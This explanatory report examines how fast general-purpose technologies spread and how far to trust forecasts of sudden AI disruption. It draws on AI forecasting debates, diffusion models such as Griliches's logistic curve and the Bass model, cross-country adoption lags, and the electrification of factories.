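# How Fast Transformative Technologies Spread, and How Far to Trust Forecasts of Sudden Disruption

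## What does it mean to say that a technology arrives suddenly or slowly?

Technological diffusion is the spread of a new technology through a population or an economy, and the accompanying changes in work, law and habit. For most major technologies, it has taken decades. A sudden-disruption forecast is a claim that a technology will instead transform society within a few years, too fast for institutions to adapt. People have made such forecasts about many inventions, and those about artificial intelligence (AI) now get the most attention.

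Whether to believe a forecast of sudden disruption depends first on what the forecaster is claiming. A technology can "arrive" as a laboratory result, as a product on sale or as a changed economy, and these may be many years apart. "Sudden" also has several meanings, and even a date like 2027 can refer to different things.

The argument throughout this report uses the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, which is one that most sectors of the economy use and that prompts further inventions. Electricity and computing are examples. The electric motor changed factories, kitchens and railways, and engineers went on to design machines that would have made no sense without it.

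### From invention to diffusion

The most widely discussed case for slow change in AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay separates four stages that people usually lump together in everyday talk. Invention is the creation of a new method or technical capability, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation is turning it into usable products. Adoption is when a person or organisation decides to start using a product, and diffusion is its wider spread, including the reorganisation that comes with it.

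A review in the online law journal Jotwell of the two authors' work gives an example from legal practice. A new version of a language model is an invention, and a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation. Adoption happens when a law firm buys the tool. Diffusion would show up later, in changes to how firms bill for research, what they teach junior lawyers and what courts expect of a brief.

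Each stage needs its own kind of evidence. Narayanan's slides, which share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, pair invention with benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and products with uplift studies (comparisons of people's work with and without a tool). Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the adaptation that follows. So when a model passes the bar exam, that is evidence about invention. It doesn't show whether the model is useful to lawyers because, as Narayanan points out, their work doesn't consist of answering exam questions.

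The self-driving car shows how many years can separate the stages. Experimental cars were steering themselves in the 1980s, but people usually date the invention to two desert races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held for driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished the first race, in March 2004, but five finished the second, in October 2005. Innovation took most of the next fifteen years. Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and turned it into a company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo began selling rides around Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, at first mostly with a safety driver on board, and opened a fully driverless service to the public there in October 2020.

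Robotaxis are spreading city by city. In September 2026 Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives the best measure of actual use: 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. That is a record for the company, but in a state of some 39 million people it is about one ride a day for every 770 residents. The cars also drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

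The diffusion of driverless cars has barely begun. It would mean households giving up a second car, cities finding new uses for car parks, courts settling who is liable when nobody is driving, and taxi drivers moving to other work. Someone in Denver who first saw an empty driver's seat in 2026 might well call the technology sudden, though an engineer who watched the 2004 race would not.

Prospect, following Narayanan and Kapoor, explains that self-driving cars took so long because roads produce too many unusual situations. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, draws a contrast with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of play against itself. AlphaZero could learn everything it needed inside a computer, while Waymo had to test each improvement in field trials. The later stages therefore set the pace of the earlier ones, because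 engineers could not finish the product until cars had been out on the road, and cars could go out only as fast as safety allowed. One of the main points in dispute is how much of AI development resembles chess in this respect and how much resembles driving.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

In the strictest sense, a technology arrives suddenly when it jumps above its earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures such jumps by how many years earlier the advance came than the old trend would have predicted. If a record has improved by one unit a year and then improves by twenty units at once, that is a discontinuity of twenty years. The group counts 10 to 100 years as moderate and 100 years or more as large. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches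 people across the board) describes a smaller jump in 2007, when chess programs advanced by the equivalent of a bit over five years of earlier progress, too little to count as moderate. The measure involves some judgement, because someone has to decide which trend to extend and how.

Growth can also be fast without any jump. The standard example in AI is the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes about half the time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time on coding tasks from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5.

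In a hypothetical case of steady doubling, a system starts with one-hour tasks, and the length of the tasks it can manage doubles every four months. A company can hand over a certain job only when the system can manage tasks that take a full working month, about 160 hours.

| Months from start | Task length (hours) | Share of the 160 hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 4 | 2.5% |
| 16 | 16 | 10% |
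| 24 | 64 | 40% |
| 32 | 256 | 160% |

After 16 months the system is a tenth of the way to 160 hours. A manager who extends the past in a straight line sees a gain of 15 hours in 16 months and expects the remaining 144 hours to take almost 13 years, but they take a little over 13 months. The manager is badly surprised, although by AI Impacts' measure the series contains no discontinuity, since every step is the same doubling as the one before.

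The series is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If the doubling time is 5.5 months instead of 4, the system reaches about 93 hours in three years rather than 512. A forecaster must also argue separately that the doubling will continue.

In the remaining sense, change is sudden when it moves faster than the institutions that have to deal with it, whatever the shape of the curve. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* opens with a case from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, a leading AI company, to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had switched them off for every customer. The essay treats the episode as a sign that AI capability is advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern and absorb it.

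Institutions can also fall behind slow technologies. In a later guide to their essay, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment. That lag doesn't mean radar or the computer arrived suddenly. Conversely, the chess programs of 2007 jumped ahead of their trend without requiring legislatures to respond. To forecast sudden disruption is to claim that a technology will outpace institutions, so evidence of a jump or of rapid doubling supports the forecast only with a further argument about how quickly people, firms and governments can respond.

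The same guide gives a reason why AI feels faster than earlier technologies, even to people who expect its effects to be slow. In the 1990s, a household typically heard about the internet, balked at the price of a computer, tried the internet at work, and bought its own connection some years later, after its members had already had some practice. A company can now give hundreds of millions of users a new AI capability at once, and each of them has to decide straight away whether to bother with it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this is deployment, which is just one step of diffusion. They think that removing the wait for access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

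### Forecasts, scenarios and dates

A forecast assigns a probability to a claim that events can later settle, such as a 30% chance that driverless taxis serve 40 US cities by the end of 2028. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, not necessarily the one its authors think most likely. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, published the best-known scenario about AI, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows AI development through 2027 to the point where AI systems take over AI research. *AI 2027* presents its story as its authors' "best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like. They say they made it as concrete and quantitative as they could because claims about the future are often vague.

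In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the host suggested that many of the specific events in the AI 2027 scenario are unlikely, but that any real future will also be full of unlikely specific events. Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, broadly agreed. He said the team had tried to get the most important points right, and that one could debate whether the scenario's dates stood for "the median or the mode or whatever".

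The distinction between a forecast's mode and its median matters more than it sounds. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event has happened. Here is an invented forecast for an AI milestone.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability that it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
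| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 18% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The most likely year is 2027, to which this forecaster gives a 25% chance. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The median is later than the most likely year because an event can come only a little earlier than expected but may come much later, or not at all.

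*AI 2027* is a similar case. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author explained that 2027 was the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, but that his median had already moved to 2028. The co-author advised readers to treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning faster than about four in five of the futures the team thought possible. Lifland's median at the time was 2031.

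Many readers missed the difference between a forecast's mode, its most likely date, and its median. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its predictions. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the newspapers had compared an old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had slipped from 2028 to December 2030, a shorter delay than a starting point of 2027 suggests.

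Narayanan and Kapoor don't think scenarios are worth writing. They say they are describing the median outcome as they see it, without numbers. When *AI 2027* asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. They won't write a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because, they say, too much depends on what people and institutions choose to do.

### The two positions in the current dispute

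One side sees AI as a general-purpose technology whose effects will take decades. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this view in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects depends on how fast people and organisations change. Progress is limited by bottlenecks, the slowest necessary steps in a process. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question becomes how to make trials faster. The paper takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and its authors plan to measure progress towards it. In an earlier guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they doubt this would eliminate the other limits. Many of them lie outside the AI system, where a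 better technical design cannot remove them.

Others expect AI to speed up its own development soon, and the rest of the world to feel the consequences shortly afterwards. They expect this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Their newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation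 gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as a system that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

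## How do new technologies spread, and how long has it taken?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, largely because earlier general-purpose technologies did. The evidence for that pattern comes from two kinds of research. Economists and marketing scholars who follow one product through one market usually find an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near a ceiling. Researchers who compared whole countries over two centuries found that a technology typically reached a country about 40 years after its invention. Most of those 40 years passed before the technology began to spread in the country, whereas an S-curve describes how it spreads once people can get it.

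### Hybrid corn

The classic study of diffusion is about seed. American farmers used to grow open-pollinated corn, which breeds freely in the field. Hybrid corn comes from crossing specially inbred parent lines, and it yields more. Breeders had a workable method by 1918, and seed companies began selling hybrids on a large scale in the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve, the standard equation for an S-curve, to the records of each state and crop-reporting district:

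Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here Y(t) is the share of corn land under hybrids in year t, and e is the constant 2.718. K is the ceiling that the share approaches. The slope b sets how fast the share climbs, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. The share climbs fastest when it is at half the ceiling. With this equation, Griliches could reduce each district's history to a starting date, a speed and a ceiling, and look for the causes of each.

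The starting dates differed by more than a decade. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) uses the year in which hybrids reached 10% of an area's corn land as the sign that good seed was on sale there. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. For much of that time southern farmers had no hybrids worth buying, so the delay doesn't show that they were slow to adopt. A hybrid that suits Iowa's growing season may do badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop hybrids region by region. Seed companies went first to the places with the most corn, and the Southeast's experiment stations produced little of use before the mid-1940s.

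Once the seed was available, the speed of adoption depended on how much farmers stood to gain. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, which meant 8 to 10 extra bushels an acre on land that gave 50 but only 3 or 4 on land that gave 20, so areas with high yields switched faster. On Griliches's scale, a slope of 1.00 meant that hybrids went from 12% to 88% of the land in four years, and a slope of 0.5 meant eight years. Individual farmers were cautious, and almost none planted their whole crop with hybrids the first time.

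The level at which adoption stopped rising also varied by region. By 1959 hybrid corn covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas it had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60%. Yields there were so low and erratic that hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

Griliches concluded that profit explained most of the pattern. He admitted that corn tended to grow poorly in the same places where people were poor, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the seed's profitability from that of farmers' education or wealth. His best evidence for separating them came from the western fringe of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor but still switched slowly.

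### Imitation, or differences between adopters

One standard explanation for the S-shaped curve of adoption is imitation. People hear about a new product from those who already have it, or wait to see how it works out for those users. Adoption is fastest in the middle because there are few users to learn from at the start and few people left to persuade near the end. Economists call models of this process epidemic models, because infectious diseases spread in much the same way.

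The other explanation is that firms adopt at different times because they differ in size, skills and other characteristics. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, describes a family of models in which each firm adopts when the technology becomes worthwhile for it, without needing contact with other adopters.

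Suppose a harvesting machine saves a farmer $10 an acre each year, and the yearly cost of owning one starts at $2,500 and falls by $100 a year. Farm sizes follow a bell curve centered on 150 acres, with about two thirds of farms between 100 and 200 acres.

| Year | Yearly cost of the machine | Smallest farm that breaks even | Share of farms with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,500 | 250 acres | 2% |
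| 5 | $2,000 | 200 acres | 16% |
| 10 | $1,500 | 150 acres | 50% |
| 15 | $1,000 | 100 acres | 84% |
| 20 | $500 | 50 acres | 98% |

Adoption in this example follows an S-curve even though the farmers don't influence each other. The price falls at a constant rate, but most farms are near the middle of the size range, and buying becomes worthwhile for them about halfway through the fall.

Both learning and profit played a part in the spread of hybrid corn. Farmers doubted the seed and learned about it by testing it on a small plot, but the differences between regions followed profit. Looking back on the study, Griliches described hybrids' rising relative yields and falling price as major driving forces.

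The two accounts imply different ways to speed up adoption. If people are waiting for reassurance, a few visible successes may be enough. If they are waiting until the product is worth its price, publicity won't help much, and the product has to become cheaper or better.

### The Bass model

The best-known mathematical version of the imitation account comes from marketing. Bass (1969) proposed that the timing of a consumer's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought, and tested the idea on eleven consumer durables. The model is a single equation:

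f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the time since launch, in years.
- F(t) is the fraction of all eventual buyers who have bought by time t, so 1 − F(t) is the fraction who have not.
- f(t) is the rate of new purchases at time t, as a fraction of all eventual buyers per year.
- p, the coefficient of innovation, is the rate at which people buy regardless of what others have done, for instance because of advertising.
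- q, the coefficient of imitation, measures how strongly existing buyers influence the rest.

The left-hand side is therefore the rate at which the remaining potential customers buy the product. It starts at p, when nobody has the product, and rises towards p + q as more people buy it.

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications of diffusion models from 15 articles. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) reports the averages as p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these values, eventual buyers who don't yet have the product buy it at a rate of 3% a year at launch. When half of all eventual buyers have it, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.22, or 22% a year.

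Solving the equation gives the whole curve:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p + q)t))

Purchases peak at t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q), where ln is the natural logarithm. Here ln(q/p) is ln(12.67), or 2.54, and p + q is 0.41, so the peak comes after about 6.2 years.

| Years since launch | Share of eventual buyers who have bought | Yearly rate among holdouts | New buyers per year, as a share of all eventual buyers |
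|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 9% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 23% | 12% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 44% | 20% | 11.0% |
| 8 | 65% | 28% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 81% | 34% | 6.3% |
| 15 | 97% | 40% | 1.1% |

After the peak, each remaining holdout is more likely to buy than before, but sales fall because so few holdouts are left. The timing of the peak is sensitive to p. If p is 0.003 instead of 0.03 and q stays the same, the peak comes after 12.6 years. If p is greater than q, sales are highest at launch and only decline from there. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives this as the usual pattern for a blockbuster film.

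An adoption curve alone can't show that word of mouth drove adoption, though people often treat q as a measure of it. Van Den Bulte and Stremersch (2004), in *Social Contagion and Income Heterogeneity in New Product Diffusion*, compared the ratio of q to p across many applications of the model and found that it was higher in countries with more unequal incomes, as one would expect if part of the S-shape comes from poorer households waiting for prices to fall. The study also has evidence for imitation. According to Muller and Peres's review of the field, *Innovation Diffusion*, it found that word of mouth mattered more, relative to advertising, in collectivist cultures. Income differences and imitation probably both shape adoption in most markets, but sales figures don't show how much each contributes.

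Muller and Peres note that the Bass model also leaves out the slow period before a product takes off, because Bass assumed that buyers start influencing one another straight away. Kohli and colleagues studied 32 consumer durables and found that an average of 8.3 years passed between the last patent before launch and the first substantial sales. Products then took another 19.6 years on average to reach peak sales. The dishwasher, which was the slowest, existed by 1889, went on the market in 1912, and reached peak sales 49 years later.

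### Why early figures cannot show where adoption will stop

In the Bass model, F(t) always approaches 100% of the people who will eventually buy, but the forecaster has to supply that number of people separately. The same is true of the ceiling K in a logistic curve.

The table below shows the spread of two hypothetical products, each starting in 1% of households. Product A has a ceiling of 30% and a slope of 0.53, while product B has a ceiling of 90% and a slope of 0.50.

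| Year | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 13.6% | 16.6% |
| 8 | 21.2% | 34.2% |
| 10 | 26.2% | 56.3% |
| 15 | 29.7% | 85.8% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 89.6% |

For four years the two products are never more than about a fifth of a percentage point apart, far less than the error in an ordinary household survey, yet one will end up in three times as many homes as the other. They look alike early on because a logistic curve far below its ceiling is almost the same as exponential growth, which gives no indication of where it will stop. The ceiling shows up only when growth begins to slow. Product A adds households fastest after a little over six years, and until about then an analyst has very little evidence of where adoption will level off. Early figures on AI adoption are ambiguous in the same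 way.

More sophisticated fitting doesn't make forecasts reliable. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* analyzes six innovations and finds that adding free parameters made the estimates drift more as new data came in. It concludes that the errors are large enough to make long-term prediction with Bass-type models problematic. Kohli and colleagues call the Bass model excellent at "backcasting" but unreliable for forecasting early in a product's life. Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating market size from something other than sales data, such as a survey of what people intend to buy.

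The ceiling on adoption can change even if it was estimated correctly. Griliches expected the ceilings for hybrid corn to change as breeders improved the seed or as the market for corn changed. So a forecast that a technology will reach nearly everyone is mostly a judgement about who will find it useful and at what price, and the early adoption curve is only weak evidence for that judgement.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

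Studies of single products provide little evidence about how long countries wait for a technology. The main source on that question is a series of papers by the economist Diego Comin and colleagues, who assembled historical data on technologies ranging from spinning machines to mobile phones. The three sets of estimates below matter most here.

| Study | Technologies | Countries | Average adoption lag |
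|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn, 2010 | 15 | 166 | 45 years |
| Comin and Mestieri, 2017 | 25 | 139 | 42 years |
| WIPO working paper | 31 | 139 | 41 years |

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Comin and Hobijn (2010) published the first of three related sets of estimates of this lag in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, added farm machinery, textiles and medical procedures, among other technologies. Fink and colleagues later added solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The average lags in the three studies agree closely, but the studies aren't fully independent, because they used the same historical database and similar methods.

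The researchers used the shape of later growth to infer when technologies such as the lorry and the telegraph reached each of 166 countries, because there is no complete record of the dates. Comin and Hobijn (2008) explain the method in a draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*. They take the logarithm of the amount of a technology in use, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of telephones. In their model, apart from a steady trend and the effect of national income, this logarithm grows quickly just after a technology arrives and more slowly later on. The slowdown comes from the term ln(t − T), where t is the current year and T is the year of arrival. That term rises by 0.69 between the first and second years after arrival, but by only 0.02 between the fortieth and forty-first. So if a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology must have arrived recently.

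For steam and motor ships, the method counts from an American patent of 1788. It gives a lag of 25 years for the United States (arrival in 1813), 80 years for Argentina (1868), 113 years for Japan (1901) and 171 years for Nigeria (1959).

The estimates are rough. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs, but they discarded about a third of the results, mostly because the implied arrival date was more than ten years before the technology was invented. Fink and colleagues kept 57% of theirs. A few very long lags also raise the averages. In the 2008 draft, the average lag was 47 years and the median was 35.

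Newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention. In the draft, Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years faster on average, and that the effect was about the same before and after 1950. In the WIPO estimates, the average lag is 117 years for mechanical spindles (1779), 75 for rail freight (1825), 51 for the telephone (1876), 14 for the personal computer (1973), 6 for the internet (1983) and 2 for 4G mobile networks (2009).

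Part of this decline comes from how the studies calculate lags. A technology from 2009 can't show a lag of 50 years in data that end in 2023, and countries still waiting for a new technology don't appear in its average. But this can't be the whole explanation, because personal computers had about three decades to spread before the older data end, and 99% of the usable estimates for them are under 20 years. The WIPO paper's more dramatic finding, that lags have fallen about six times faster for technologies invented since 1990, has much weaker support. It rests on 2G, 3G and 4G, which are successive versions of one technology, and operators could put new equipment on existing masts.

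Evidence from consumer products is mixed. Muller and Peres cite strong evidence that diffusion has accelerated over time, and a study of 12 product categories that found the acceleration came from earlier take-off. But in Kohli and colleagues' data, the time between invention and launch was no shorter for recent products than for old ones. The time from launch to peak sales appeared to fall, but that comparison excluded the video recorder, CD player, personal computer and mobile phone because their sales had not yet peaked, and excluding recent products that are still growing makes recent products look faster than they are.

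### Having a technology and using it a lot

A country can have a technology for decades and still use very little of it. Economists call how much people use a technology once they have it "intensity of use", and it follows a different pattern from the spread of ownership.

*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures how many years a country trails the United States by finding when the United States last had the same amount of a technology per person. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States did in 1949, so it was 41 years behind. Spain had about as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. The countries that trailed the United States by more than 50 years in 1970 didn't generate enough electricity to keep one 60-watt bulb burning for each inhabitant.

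Technology can explain much of the income gap between countries, even though people in India have computers and mobile phones too, because countries also differ in how much they use each technology. Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries, poor and rich countries converged in how long technologies took to arrive but diverged in how intensively they used them. Averaged over all the technologies studied, use in countries outside the West was 47% of the Western level, even after allowing for the lower demand that comes with lower incomes. For cars it was about 27%. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated trends into a model of economic growth, the model reproduced about three quarters of the widening in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

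Fink and colleagues put the overall figure at 53%, but they found that developing countries had reached 98% of the rich-country level for 3G and 135% for 4G. They measured these mobile networks by the number of people living within range of a signal, so a farmer with 4G coverage but no phone is counted. The result shows that operators built masts quickly in poorer countries, but not that people there use mobile data as much as people in rich countries do.

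Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, examined about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that the curve also changes shape, and is no longer logistic, when the measure includes how much each adopter uses. The share of homes with electricity has to level off because it can't exceed 100%, but electricity use per person can keep growing, since a household that first powered two lamps may later add a refrigerator, air conditioning and an electric car. On Comin and Hobijn's measures, growth is fastest at the beginning and then settles into a long upward trend with no apparent ceiling.

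A forecaster who sees a technology's adoption level off at 90% of firms might therefore conclude that its effects are nearly complete, when most of the growth in use is still to come. Conversely, a survey that counts everyone who has tried a product once can make a technology look established when few people depend on it.

### How far the averages apply

Almost everything above describes technologies that succeeded. Kohli and colleagues restricted their sample to successful products, partly because data on failures are hard to find. Lilien and colleagues warn that forecasts from such data have a "success bias". Suppose a company looks up five comparable products and finds that each reached 80% of households. If three products failed for every one that succeeded, and nobody kept sales figures for the failures, the average for all such products was nearer 20%.

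The cross-country studies have the same weakness. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with broad coverage across rich and poor countries, and treated them as representative of everything invented in the period. The supersonic airliner isn't among them. The lag for a technology that never caught on has no end, so it can't be included in an average. This bias makes adoption look faster than it is for a typical invention. That is a reason for more caution about a new technology that has yet to prove itself, but it matters less for one that hundreds of millions of people already use.

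Measuring from the date of invention instead makes adoption look slower, because the lag then includes years in which there was no product to adopt. The result also depends heavily on what counts as the invention. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, long before solar panels could compete with a power station, and get an average lag of 56 years. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, when the engineering was already finished, and get 2 years. If they had dated solar power from a comparable point, much of that difference would disappear. They date electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although Americans were already driving such cars around 1900.

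The averages are also a poor guide to how fast the leading country adopts technologies. Comin and Hobijn weight every estimate equally, so the telegraph's arrival in Bolivia counts as much as its arrival in Britain. They found that the United States and Britain had adopted new technologies much faster than the rest of the world. By their estimate, steamships took 25 years to reach the United States but about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample. Fink and colleagues likewise found that advanced economies typically adopted technologies 20 to 80 years ahead of the global average. An average of 45 years for technologies to arrive therefore doesn't show that AI can't transform the American economy by 2035. The better evidence is how long technologies took to spread within the leading countries after arriving there, which varies very widely.

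### Penicillin, smartphones and tractors

Penicillin is one of the fastest cases. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing his bacteria, but he couldn't purify the active substance, and little came of it for a decade. A team in Oxford showed in 1940 that penicillin cured infected mice, and treated its first patient in 1941. By mid-1944, American factories were making enough to treat the Allied wounded in Normandy. Ordinary American pharmacies began to sell it in March 1945, 17 years after Fleming's discovery but only about four years after the first patient. The war explains much of the speed, because governments paid for factories and pushed rival companies to share what they learned. Penicillin was also easy to adopt, because doctors already knew how to give injections and a patient who had been dying of an infection could be visibly better within days.

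Smartphones spread almost as fast, at least when measured from the usual starting point, Apple's release of the iPhone in 2007. In Pew Research Center surveys, 35% of American adults had a smartphone in 2011 and 81% had one in 2019. Mobile networks already existed, and most buyers already had a mobile phone and a monthly plan, so they were replacing one device with a better one, often when they renewed their contract. Measured from the first call on a handheld mobile phone, in 1973, smartphones took 40 years to reach half of American adults.

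Tractors spread much more slowly. Comin and Mestieri give an average lag of 57 years from their invention in 1892, and Fink and colleagues give 65. Neither figure is reliable. In the WIPO estimates, at least half of the 86 countries have a lag of about 69 years, which would put the tractor's arrival in 1961, the year the United Nations' standard series of farm statistics begins. The estimates for fertiliser cluster at the same year. Dozens of countries surely didn't get their first tractors at once, so these lags probably reflect the start of the data rather than the arrival of tractors.

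The evidence from American history is firmer, and it also shows slow diffusion. Tractors did not outnumber horses and mules on American farms until 1954, about six decades after their invention, even though the country had large farms, cheap fuel and its own tractor industry. Early tractors were heavy and expensive, and until the mid-1920s most could plough a field but couldn't work between rows of growing corn, so a farmer who bought one still had to keep horses. Griliches noted that a tractor is also worth more on a large farm than on a small one. A horse the farmer already owned cost little to keep for another season and ate what the farm grew. To get the full benefit of a tractor, the farmer had to sell the team, plant other crops on the land that had grown its feed, and often take on more acres, much as factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to get the full benefit of electric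 motors.

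## Why do the benefits of a major technology lag behind its adoption?

American manufacturers began to run machines with electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity didn't rise sharply until the 1920s. Economists often cite this delay to argue that a powerful technology can be in use for a generation before it makes much difference to the economy. The usual explanation is that a firm must not only buy the technology but also make complementary investments, such as redesigning its buildings, training its workers and changing how managers organise the work. Until the firm has made these changes, the new technology may do little more than the old one did.

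The economist Paul David made the case famous in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). Much of the engineering detail comes from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned long metal line shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. When a line shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room.

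Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, and the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower went on sale in 1885. At first, factory owners usually replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts, belts and machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill gained cheap water power from a dam upriver, but work on the weaving floor did not change.

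In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning a total of about a mile of shafting. A foreman could now shut down one department while another worked late. Factories that switched to this "group drive" typically used 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even the largest of these savings lowered total cost by less than 1%.

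The bigger gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. With no shafts overhead, owners could arrange machines in the order the work required. They could also install cranes, improve the lighting and move one machine without disturbing its neighbours. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. The reports came from early adopters, so the average factory may well have gained less.

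Unit drive spread slowly. Each motor had to be strong enough for the hardest work its machine would ever do, so the motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor serving the whole group. Toolmakers also had to redesign their products, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range. In 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many jobs. Devine concludes that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War.

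Getting the full benefit of electric motors often required a new building. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes single-storey factories where materials moved in a line through the plant and the walls could be lighter because they no longer supported heavy shafts. The owner of a sound four-storey mill couldn't get these advantages just by buying motors. An owner who was willing to build also needed someone who knew how to design such a factory. David, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), wrote that people had to work out the details in many kinds of factory and many places, which gradually produced a body of experienced architects and engineers.

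### When productivity rose

Devine's figures allow a comparison between the spread of motors and the growth of productivity in American manufacturing.

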